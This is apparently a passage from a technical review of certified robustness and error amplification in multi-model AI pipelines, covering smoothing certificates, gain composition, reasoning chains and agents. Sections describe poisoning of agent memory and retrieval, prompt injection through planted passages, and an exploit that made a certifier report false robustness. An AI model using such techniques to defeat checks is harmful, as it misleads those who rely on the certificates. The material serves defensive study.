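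The kind of noise determines which changes the certificate covers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* covers changes to the image but not to the text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses more than one type of perturbation.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies robustness to l2 changes in the numerical features of network traffic. Its attack experiment used l-infinity perturbations with the same numerical limits, but an l-infinity limit of 0.15 on 16 features allows an l2 change of up to 0.6. Accuracy under attack was always higher than certified accuracy, but this doesn't directly test the certificate, which doesn't cover all the attacks.

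Attackers of retrieval systems often plant a document rather than edit the question. *SMSR* (2026) considers AI agents that store text from past sessions and retrieve it later, where an attacker controls a limited number of the candidate entries. Its certificate works like random deletion. Suppose there are 20 candidates, the attacker controls one, and each run uses five chosen at random. Three quarters of the runs exclude the attacker's entry, so it can change at most 25% of the votes. An answer with more than 75% of the votes before the attack therefore keeps its majority. If the attacker controls two entries, they can affect about 45% of the runs, and the answer needs about 95% of the votes before the attack to keep its majority.

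*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives conditions under which its retrieval-stage defence withstands a stated number of poisoned documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages in a way that limits how far poisoned ones can shift the result's meaning, and certifies an upper bound on that shift. It focuses on false or misleading passages and excludes prompt injection, in which a planted passage contains instructions for the language model.

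## Measured error growth in chains of models

Multiplying gains avoids the many runs that smoothing needs, but the product is useful only if it is reasonably close to the error growth in real chains. Closeness matters most when a system repeats one step many times, as when a language model reasons in stages or an agent makes a series of tool calls.

Suppose every step has gain L and adds an error of at most ε of its own. The formula for internal errors then becomes a geometric series, and the error after n steps is at most

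ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If L is below 1, this sum never exceeds ε / (1 − L), however long the chain. If L is exactly 1, it is nε. Above 1, it grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Gain per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 | 4.1 million |

Unlike an error added at every step, a perturbation of the original input enters the chain only once, so ten steps with a gain of 0.8 leave at most 11% of it. But if every step receives the original input again, the perturbation enters each time and acts like a fresh error.

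### Loops

In a loop, a module's output eventually affects its own input, so there is no last stage at which to stop multiplying. Suppose one model writes a draft, a second comments on it, and the first revises the draft using the comments. The writer has a gain of 2, the reviewer has a gain of 0.3, and each adds an error of up to 0.01. Once the exchange settles, the errors a in the draft and b in the comments satisfy

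a ≤ 2b + 0.01 and b ≤ 0.3a + 0.01.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives a ≤ 0.6a + 0.03, so a is at most 0.075. This bound exists because the gains around the loop multiply to less than 1 (here, 0.6), which control engineers call the small-gain condition. With a reviewer gain of 0.5, the product is 1 and the inequality becomes a ≤ a + 0.03, which puts no limit on a.

For more than two modules, we put the gains in a matrix, with one entry for the effect of each module's output on each other module. The errors stay bounded if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, is below 1. This radius gives the long-run growth rate under repeated multiplication by the matrix. If three agents each read the other two with a gain of 0.4, the radius is 0.8, and no agent's error exceeds five times the error that each one adds. Adding a fourth agent with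 the same gains raises the radius to 1.2, so the condition no longer guarantees a bound. Checking pairs of agents would miss this, since the gains between any two multiply to only 0.16.

A spectral radius below 1 guarantees that errors stay bounded, but they can still be large. Three stages in a row, each with a gain of 10, form no loop, so their gain matrix has a spectral radius of zero, yet the chain can multiply an error by 1,000.

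Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove a similar result for linear systems. Their matrix contains the signed effects between modules, so effects can cancel. Suppose two modules each retain 0.6 of their own error. The first adds 0.6 times the second's error, and the second subtracts 0.6 times the first's. The signed matrix has a spectral radius of about 0.85, so errors die out. A matrix of gains omits the signs and has a spectral radius of 1.2. The small-gain condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

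Their experimental evidence for amplification is weak. In a simulated system, they compared a predictor trained on observed sequences with one that knew the true causal structure. The difference in squared error was 3.39 when the chain of dependencies had one level and 4.24 when it had eight, but only 3.31 at six levels. The rank correlation between depth and this difference was 0.54 across the six depths tested, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in seven.

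According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, loops can also remove the protection that deterministic later stages get from a certified first stage with a discrete output. In a loop, the first stage runs again on new inputs, which its certificate for the original input may not cover.

### A robot controller with a reasoning loop

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested whether repeated steps multiply sensitivity in a real model. The model, RD-VLA, controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Before choosing a movement, it refines an internal state by applying the same layers 12 times. This number can be changed without retraining.

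They attacked the camera images with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value and measured the average change in the robot's action, a list of seven numbers. Dividing the l2 length of this change by 8/255 gives the amplification:

| Passes through the loop | Amplification | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.68 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 48.70 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 48.96 | 0.30 |

In an experiment with random noise, RD-VLA's amplification was 4.61 and that of OpenVLA-OFT, a model without a reasoning loop, was 0.56. Trinh and colleagues attributed the whole ratio of 8.22 to RD-VLA's 12 passes through its reasoning loop, which implies a gain of 1.192 per pass. Under this multiplicative model, going from 8 to 12 passes should double the amplification, but the increase was only a factor of 1.005.

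This result refutes the product as a prediction but not as an upper bound, since only a measurement above a bound can refute it. If one pass had a proven gain of 1.5, four more could raise the sensitivity by a factor of up to 5.1, and the measured 1.005 is well within that limit. The figure of 1.192 describes the average effect of random noise, so it is not a bound. The two models also differ in size and in the layers that produce the action.

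A valid bound can be far from typical behaviour. Suppose a step triples errors on a fifth of its inputs and halves them on the rest. Its worst-case gain is 3, so the bound for 20 steps is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But a typical run has four triplings and 16 halvings, which shrink an error to about a thousandth of its original size.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that RD-VLA's loop quickly converges to a fixed point, a state that further passes leave unchanged. Extra passes would then not change the model's sensitivity, and the amplification would come from the image encoder and from how the fixed point depends on the image. They rule out the final layer because its spectral norm is only 0.091.

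The repeated-step formula shows what this explanation requires. Let each pass have gain a for the internal state and gain b for the image features. If every pass receives those features, a change of size d in them can move the state after k passes by at most

b · d · (1 − aᵏ) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.5, the bound reaches 94% of its limit after four passes and 99.6% after eight, so going from eight passes to 12 would raise it by a factor of only 1.004. The measured amplification was almost the same at four passes as at eight, so the loop would have to converge even faster than this. It would also have to use the image features on every pass or have several fixed points. Without further input, repeating a function with a gain below 1 leads to the same state from every starting point, so all information about the image would be lost.

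Another possible explanation for the flat results is that the action was already changing about as much as it could, in which case more passes could not increase the change even if each had a gain above 1. When Trinh and colleagues halved the attack to 4/255, the average change in the action fell only from 1.536 to 1.510, so the amplification nearly doubled, from 49 to 96. The amplification therefore depends too strongly on the size of the attack to be a slope. Trinh and colleagues interpret this saturation as further evidence that the loop settles into a stable state. A test with perturbations small enough that halving them also halves the change in the action would help separate the two explanations.

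In DeepThinkVLA, another model in the study, which writes out its reasoning as text, amplification also depends on attack size. As the limit on a simpler attack rose 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the change in the action only doubled, from 0.52 to 1.03, so the amplification fell from 66.6 to 8.2. With random noise, the amplification was 1.84. An amplification figure is therefore hard to interpret without the size and type of the perturbation.

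The study also compares measured amplification with a product of spectral norms. The product is 855.8 for the layers of OpenVLA-OFT that produce the action, while the measured amplification of the whole model was 0.56. The gap exaggerates how loose the product is, because the measurement used random noise, included the image encoder, and divided by the noise per pixel value instead of the length of the whole noise vector.

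### Steps that depend on all earlier steps

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* that errors grow when language models reason in text. They trained Qwen-1.5B, Llama-1B and Gemma-2B to carry out graph algorithms step by step, including Bellman–Ford, on graphs of ten nodes. They then compared the loss at the final step when the model continued from its own earlier steps with the loss when it received the correct steps. The difference is the increase in loss caused by accumulated errors.

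Each step in such a chain can depend on every earlier one, so Li and colleagues sum over paths, as in the bound for branching networks, with Jacobian norms as the gains. If every norm is c, the factor for an error made n steps earlier is

c · (1 + c)ⁿ⁻¹.

With c = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 after one step, 2.5 after five and 19 after ten. It grows exponentially even though each individual gain is below 1, because the number of paths grows too. The factor stays bounded if the gains from all earlier steps to the next one always add up to less than 1.

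The table gives results for Bellman–Ford. The bound combines this factor with the errors at individual steps and a correction for curvature.

| Steps | Qwen: loss difference | Qwen: bound | Llama: loss difference | Llama: bound | Gemma: loss difference | Gemma: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 3,300 | 0.09 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 54,000 | 0.48 | 35,000 |
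| 4 | 0.47 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 550,000 | 1.21 | 76,000 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 1.84 | 4.3 million | 2.11 | 320,000 |

For Qwen, the bound is six to nine times the measured difference. At five steps, it is 2.3 million times too high for Llama and 150,000 times too high for Gemma. Li and colleagues trace this mainly to the curvature term. Its constant, which limits how fast the Jacobian can change, is about 6 for Qwen and more than 3,000 for Llama.

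The amplification factor computed from the measured Jacobians grows exponentially with the number of steps. Li and colleagues write that it closely tracks the loss, but the loss differences do not clearly grow exponentially. Exponential growth would multiply them by a constant factor at each step, whereas Llama's differences rose sixfold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.2-fold. The formula 0.05 × n^2.6, where n is the number of earlier steps, gives 0.30, 0.87 and 1.84 for the last three rows, almost exactly the measured values. Four points are too few to establish either an exponential or a power law, but in these measurements errors accumulated faster than linearly with the number of steps.

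These bounds could not support a certificate even if they were tighter, because Li and colleagues used the largest Jacobian norm found in the dataset, not a proven maximum.

The factor may still be useful for comparing training methods. Training Qwen to run Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with 1-bit instead of 32-bit weights lowered the factor from 34.4 to 9.3. Errors at individual steps increased, but the loss difference fell from 2.3 to 0.9. On Bellman–Ford, however, 4-bit training cut the loss difference by two thirds while the factor fell by only 6%, so reduced amplification cannot explain most of that improvement.

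### How the next question is built

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error amplification in step-by-step reasoning. A model answers a series of questions, and a rule builds each new question from the earlier questions and answers. To compute 7 × 26, for example, the rule asks for 7 × 2, multiplies the answer by 10, asks for 7 × 6 and adds the results. If the model answers 15 instead of 14 to the first question, the final result is 192 instead of 182. The mistake grows tenfold even though the model answers the later question correctly. A mistake of 1 in 7 × 6 would change the result by only 1.

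Let φ be the model's gain and δ the rule's gain. When the rule uses the latest answer, an error passes through both, so the gain per step is φδ. In most cases, the accumulated error stays bounded if φδ is below 1, grows linearly if it equals 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

The exception occurs when φ is below 1 and δ is above 1. The rule can then build the next question from the previous question alone, in which case the error bypasses the model and grows by a factor of δ. For example, if φ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, then φδ = 0.75. The error in the questions never exceeds six times the model's own error if every question depends on the latest answer, but it can reach 67 times that error after ten updates if the rule can switch to using earlier questions.

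Zhang and colleagues prove that no smaller bound follows from these gains, because some chain reaches this bound for every choice of φ and δ. They therefore call the amplification factor exact, but it is exact only for the worst chain with those gains, and the error in a particular chain can be much smaller. They assume that every step is deterministic. If either the model or the rule has no finite gain, the final error can be arbitrarily large, even when the model's answers are always very close to correct.

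### Tool calls and independent failures

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report much milder growth. They score each response between 0 and 1 for missing or wrong facts and for its distance in meaning from the correct facts, then add the scores over a series of tool calls. After ten calls, the average total was 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B. In chains of up to 60 calls, the total kept rising by 0.50 to 0.55 per call.

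When the total error rises steadily, the error of each response stays level. The repeated-step formula gives the error at the last step, not the sum over all steps, so this pattern corresponds to a gain below 1, not exactly 1. The level depends on the scoring, since giving full weight to distance in meaning instead of to facts lowered it by 80%. The tools returned fixed, stored responses, so the experiment left out errors from unreliable tools.

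Fan and colleagues also prove that the total is unlikely to exceed its expected value by more than a multiple of √T, where T is the number of calls. The square root applies only to this deviation, while the expected total can grow in proportion to T. With probability at least 1 − η, the deviation is below

(1 + C) · √(2T · ln(1/η)), with C = α / (1 − βB).

Here α limits how strongly one response can affect later ones, β is the share of this influence that survives each further call, and B is the number of later queries that one response directly affects. The proof assumes that influence fades, with βB below 1, a form of the small-gain condition. It therefore cannot show that real agents avoid exponential growth.

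The bound is also very loose for short chains. With α = 1, β = 0.7, B = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, it allows a deviation of 33.5 after ten calls, although the total cannot exceed 10. Even with α = 0, it allows a deviation of 7.7, which still exceeds 10 when added to the observed average of about 5.

A simpler model treats each step as either right or wrong. If each of ten agents has an independent 5% chance of a mistake, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 100 agents it is 99.4%. Without independence, the chance of failure for ten agents can range from 5%, if they all fail on the same inputs, to 50%, if no two fail on the same input. The model also assumes that no agent can repair an earlier mistake.

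### When errors shrink, level off or grow

Errors shrink when each step moves different states towards the same correct answer and adds little error of its own. Li and colleagues prove that a small transformer can learn such a process. They trained it to imitate gradient descent, in which each step moves an estimate closer to the solution and so shrinks any error in it. In their experiments, longer chains gave a lower final loss.

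If new errors keep arising, correction leads to a steady level instead of zero. Suppose each agent in the right-or-wrong model has a 5% chance of spoiling a correct result, but also a 30% chance of repairing a wrong one. The chance p that the result is wrong then changes at each step to

0.7p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.65p + 0.05.

This is the repeated-step formula with a gain of 0.65, and p never exceeds 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%, however many agents there are. Without repair, p approaches 100% as agents are added. A checking agent helps only if it can recognise a mistake without relying on the same wrong information. Fan and colleagues recommend consulting an authoritative source again about every nine calls, because an influence that shrinks to 70% of its previous size with each call is by then below 5% of its original size.

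Errors grow in proportion to the number of steps when each step passes on earlier errors unchanged and adds its own, as in a running total. They can grow faster when a step magnifies an earlier result, like the multiplication by 10, or combines many results that contain the same mistake. For this faster growth to continue, the steps that the errors actually pass through must keep increasing them. In the earlier TinyLlama test, the change grew by a factor of about 1.5 per block, far less than the blocks' Lipschitz bounds allowed.

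Even exponential error growth eventually stops if the output has a limited range. A probability cannot be wrong by more than 1, and a robot arm can move only a limited distance. So when the error stops growing, the chain may be correcting mistakes, or the output may already be about as wrong as it can be.

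## What a robustness claim about a multi-model system must state

Other people can check a proof about a pipeline only if they know exactly what it covers. Take an invented system that decides which chest X-rays a radiologist should read urgently. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, a scoring model turns that list into a risk score between 0 and 1, and a rule marks the image as urgent if the score is above 0.7. For one image with a score of 0.9, a complete claim might look like this:

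| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Perturbations | Any change to the image with an l2 length below 0.2 (224 by 224 grey pixels, values from 0 to 1) |
| Decision | The image stays marked as urgent |
| Gains and regions | Encoder: 2, within 0.5 of the image. Scoring model: 0.5, within 1 of the encoder's original output |
| Wiring | Each stage reads only the previous stage's output |
| Method | Both gains are proven upper bounds |
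| Coverage | The system classifies 610 of 1,000 test images correctly with a radius of at least 0.2 |

The score can fall by 0.2 before it reaches the threshold, and the gains multiply to 1, so the budget is 0.2. The two regions would each allow 0.5.

If the claim doesn't name the norm, a reader could mistake a certified l2 radius of 0.2 for a limit per pixel. Changing all 50,176 pixels by 0.2 gives an l2 length of 0.2 × 224 = 44.8, which is 224 times the certified radius.

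The claim needs to state the decision it covers because it doesn't protect the score, which could drop from 0.9 to just above 0.7. If the hospital later sorts urgent images by score, a perturbation within the radius could move this patient from the front of the queue to the back.

Suppose the scoring model's gain holds only within 0.3 of the encoder's original output, not within 1. A perturbation of 0.2 can move that output by 0.4, beyond that limit, so the correct budget is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. Someone who knew the gains but not the regions where they hold would still calculate 0.2.

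A bypass can reduce the budget further. If the scoring model also receives a thumbnail of the image, and that path can change the score by 3 per unit of image change, the gains of the two paths add up to 4 and the budget falls to 0.05. In a system that chooses among several models, the wiring includes the rule for choosing, since a cascade can produce a false certificate even when each model's own certificate is true.

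The claim must state how each number was obtained, because the method determines whether the number is a guaranteed bound. If the encoder's gain of 2 is only the steepest slope found on test images and its true Lipschitz constant is 3, the gains justify a radius of only 0.133. For randomized smoothing, the claim must also state the probability of a false certificate and that the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, not to a single run.

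A robustness claim must state its coverage, the fraction of inputs that have certificates. Without it, the claim can be true but tell the reader almost nothing. For example, a system can be described as having certificates at radius 0.2 even if only ten images in 1,000 have them.

Koomullil proposes attaching a machine-readable record, the Universal Assurance Card, to each answer from a high-stakes system. The card has fields for the budget, the unverified stages and the conditions of use. The budget field holds a bare number, which Koomullil defines as an l2 radius, where larger is better. Some implementations might instead store the largest observed drift, where smaller is better, so Koomullil recommends a separate field or a tag to tell the two apart.

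### From theorem to program

A correct theorem can still produce false certificates if the program underestimates a gain. The power method repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a random vector, then measures how much the matrix stretches the result. It underestimates the gain whenever it stops early. Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm of the matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. Each step then replaces M with MᵀM, takes the Frobenius norm again and takes a root to undo the squaring.

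For a matrix that triples one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, the true norm is 3, and the first three estimates are:

| Estimate | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 2 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 3 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

Using the power method's first estimate would make the certified radius 34% too large, and the same error in each of ten layers would make it about 19 times the correct value. If the power method started from the vector (0, 1), it would return 1 however long it ran.

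In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) traced the false certificates in the GloRo code to a different mistake. The code rescales the vector to length 1 after each step, first adding 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are tiny, the added number can exceed the length, which makes the estimate too low.

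To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This barely changes the network's true Lipschitz constants, but the code's estimates fell sharply. As a result, the code reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images in the 10,000-image test set, so the true figure is at most about 13%. Anyone could publish such a network with a high robustness score, and the standard tool would confirm it.

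The code had two more flaws. It certified any input whose output scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. When the weights were close to the smallest numbers that 32-bit arithmetic normally represents, the code also rounded the Lipschitz constant to zero and certified every input.

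Tobler and colleagues then wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which checked the code against a formal definition of robustness. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. The table compares its certified robust accuracy with that of the GloRo code on networks that do not trigger the flaws.

| Data and l2 radius | Accuracy | Verified certifier | GloRo code | Time to compute the bounds |
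|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

Ensuring soundness barely reduces certified accuracy here, though the CIFAR-10 network is far less accurate than the best certifiable networks. Once the bounds are computed, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds.

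The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof uses a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. It also models the network in exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds at every step. A proven limit on the rounding error would account for this difference. If rounding moves each score by at most e, it can reduce the margin by 2e on the original input and by another 2e on the perturbed one, so subtracting 4e from the computed margin gives a safe radius. With a margin of 2.0, this reduces the radius by 0.2% if e = 0.001 and by 20% if e = 0.1, which is conceivable in low-precision arithmetic.

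### Loose bounds and failed attacks

A network can have a useless bound without being fragile. In one of Tobler and colleagues' examples, a network with two tiny weights has a true Lipschitz constant of about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸ for the gap between its two scores. The verified certifier returned 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is sound but about 3 × 10²⁶ times too high. An input at distance 1 from the decision boundary would get a certified radius of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Likewise, the language model's bound of 10²⁶⁴ doesn't show whether the model is fragile.

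Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. Heavy data augmentation can make a network robust without providing a way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives an input's exact distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny, so the classifier can be certifiable without being robust.

Failed attacks don't supply a bound either. On the MNIST network in the table, several standard attacks left 97.46% of decisions unchanged at radius 0.3, while the verified certifier proved 95.74% stable, counting both right and wrong decisions. The true share lies between these figures, so a claim should report both. An attack that succeeds inside a certified radius, however, proves that the theorem, the code or one of the assumptions is wrong.

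### A claim that mixes proof and measurement

Andric's BlockCert, the source of the TinyLlama error test, uses the word "certified" differently. In most of its experiments, a block qualifies if its re-implementation comes within 0.01 of the original output on at least 94% of the test tokens and preserves the model's loss on most of them. The end-to-end error bound then combines ingredients of very different strength:

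| Ingredient | Status |
|---|---|
| Composition formula | Proved in Lean |
| Error of each block | Largest value measured on ten prompts, 251 tokens in total |
| Gains of the two-layer networks that follow attention | Proved for five of the 22 blocks, on a ball of radius 1 |
| Gains of the attention layers | Calculated from the weights, valid only for inputs of limited size |
| The errors and gains hold for every input | Assumed |

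The theorem needs the assumption in the last row. Andric acknowledges this and describes the certificates as evidence about the tested prompts, not as guarantees for future ones. The restriction to a ball of radius 1 is also a problem in practice. Andric's changes to block 15 moved its output by up to 4.26, so the later blocks may have received inputs for which their gains were unproven.

BlockCert is more useful as an example of good record-keeping. Each certificate lists the thresholds, the measured values, and a cryptographic hash of every file, which is a short code that changes if the file does. A small program repeats the measurements and compares the hashes, so outsiders can confirm which model and data the figures describe.

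### Dividing a tolerance before building

Composition also lets designers set limits for each stage before any of the models exist, so that separate teams can build and test them. Suppose the final output of a three-stage system may be wrong by at most 0.1 when its input is off by 0.01. The designers could allow gains of 2, 1.5 and 1. The input error then contributes 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, which leaves 0.07 for errors that arise inside the stages. If each stage may add an error of 0.02, the first contributes 0.03 after the second stage amplifies it, and the other two contribute 0.02 each, which uses up the tolerance exactly.

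If the second team cannot get its gain below 2.5, the total error rises to 0.14. To compensate, the first team would have to cut its error from 0.02 to 0.004. The designers learn this before they connect the stages. The method works when the stages have small proven gains, as networks with built-in constraints do. With gains in the hundreds of thousands, like those of the TinyLlama blocks, there is no realistic way to divide the allowed error among the stages.

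The same arithmetic shows which stage is worth improving. In the X-ray system, proving that the gains hold on larger regions would not increase the budget of 0.2, because the threshold sets it, but halving either gain would double the budget.

Before retraining a stage, it makes sense to check whether its bound is loose. If the encoder's bound is 2 and the steepest slope found is 1.8, a better proof can lower the bound by at most 10%. If the steepest slope found is 0.2, a better proof might lower the bound tenfold without changing the encoder.

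### Replacing one model

When the hospital installs a new encoder, the old encoder's gain and region no longer apply. The scoring model's local gain may not apply either, although that model is unchanged, because its proof covers a region around the old encoder's output and the new encoder may map the same image outside that region. The threshold's input margin also has to be recomputed because the score changes. A global gain for the scoring model would still hold. If the hospital replaces the scoring model instead, the encoder's gain and region remain valid, since the encoder still receives the same images. In a loop, every stage is downstream of every other, so one replacement can invalidate all the local certificates. In each case the hospital also has to measure the coverage again.

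A proven limit on the difference between the old and new models can avoid some of this work, because nobody has to analyse the new encoder's gain. Suppose the new encoder is a compressed copy whose output is always within 0.1 of the old one's. If the image changes by δ, the new encoder's output lies within 2δ + 0.1 of the old encoder's output for the original image. The score then differs from 0.9 by at most half of that, δ + 0.05, and stays above 0.7 as long as δ is below 0.15. The budget therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.15. The limit of 0.1 has to hold for every image within the new budget, so measuring it on test images isn't enough.

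Changing the data can have the same effect as changing a model. The retriever in the earlier example had an input margin of 0.03, half the gap between similarities of 0.80 and 0.74. Adding a document with a similarity of 0.79 cuts the margin to 0.005.

Koomullil's card therefore records hashes of the model, the prompt template and the document collection. It also has an expiry time, and Koomullil suggests illustrative limits of seven days for legal research, 24 hours for clinical use and one hour for agents that take actions. A proof about fixed files doesn't go out of date, so comparing hashes is the more direct test, but an expiry time helps with changes that no hash covers. The card's built-in consistency check doesn't cover the expiry time, so the receiving system has to enforce it.

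### What stability leaves out

A stable answer can be wrong. In Koomullil's invented clinical example, a card shows no changed answers across 50 rewordings of the question, but 8% of the answer's content, by weight, contradicts the retrieved documents. A separate comparison with those documents detects the contradiction. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer when the model runs, and they know of no method that comes close.

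Distance is also an imperfect measure of change in meaning, in both images and text. A claim can instead define its perturbations by meaning, such as all rotations of up to 5 degrees, but the proof must then cover that whole set, which an l2 radius usually doesn't.

A bound also does not limit what several models can do together. A model that finds software weaknesses and a model that writes working code may jointly produce attacks that neither could produce alone. Small gains in both models mean only that a slightly different request leads to a slightly different attack.

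Preventing harmful actions requires checking the actions themselves, and those checks catch only what their rules cover. Koomullil tested a gate that used Lean to check conditions before an agent could change files. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions injected in the experiment, more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns but short of the 95% target. The proofs were valid, but the conditions did not cover the unsafe actions that got through.

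### What standards ask for

The main international standard on this kind of proof is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose second part covers formal methods. It requires a stability criterion to define the input set, the output set and the expected property, which must hold for every input in the set, not only for test examples. To compare two networks, assessors must use the same task, inputs and objective. The standard also states that a local guarantee for one sample does not extend to other samples.

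These requirements match the first two rows of the X-ray table, perturbations and decision. The standard has nothing that corresponds to gains at each interface or to wiring, because it defines stability for a single neural network, and none of its clause headings concerns systems of several networks. Developers could apply the standard to a chain of networks by treating it as one large network, but this is harder when the chain includes a search index or a tool call.

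Newer draft standards use broader language. ISO/IEC's draft third part, on statistical methods, defines stability as a property of "an AI system", although ISO/IEC still describes that part's scope as neural networks. A draft European standard on accuracy and robustness, linked to the EU's AI Act, addresses organisations that sell or deploy AI systems (Serbian edition, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2*, 2025). Applying a requirement to a whole system doesn't by itself explain how to combine evidence about its parts.

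Developers can also use robustness evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A composed certificate could support one step of the argument, for example that sensor noise below a stated size cannot cause the system to cancel an urgent X-ray. The argument would still need evidence that the noise stays below that size in practice and that the original decision was right.
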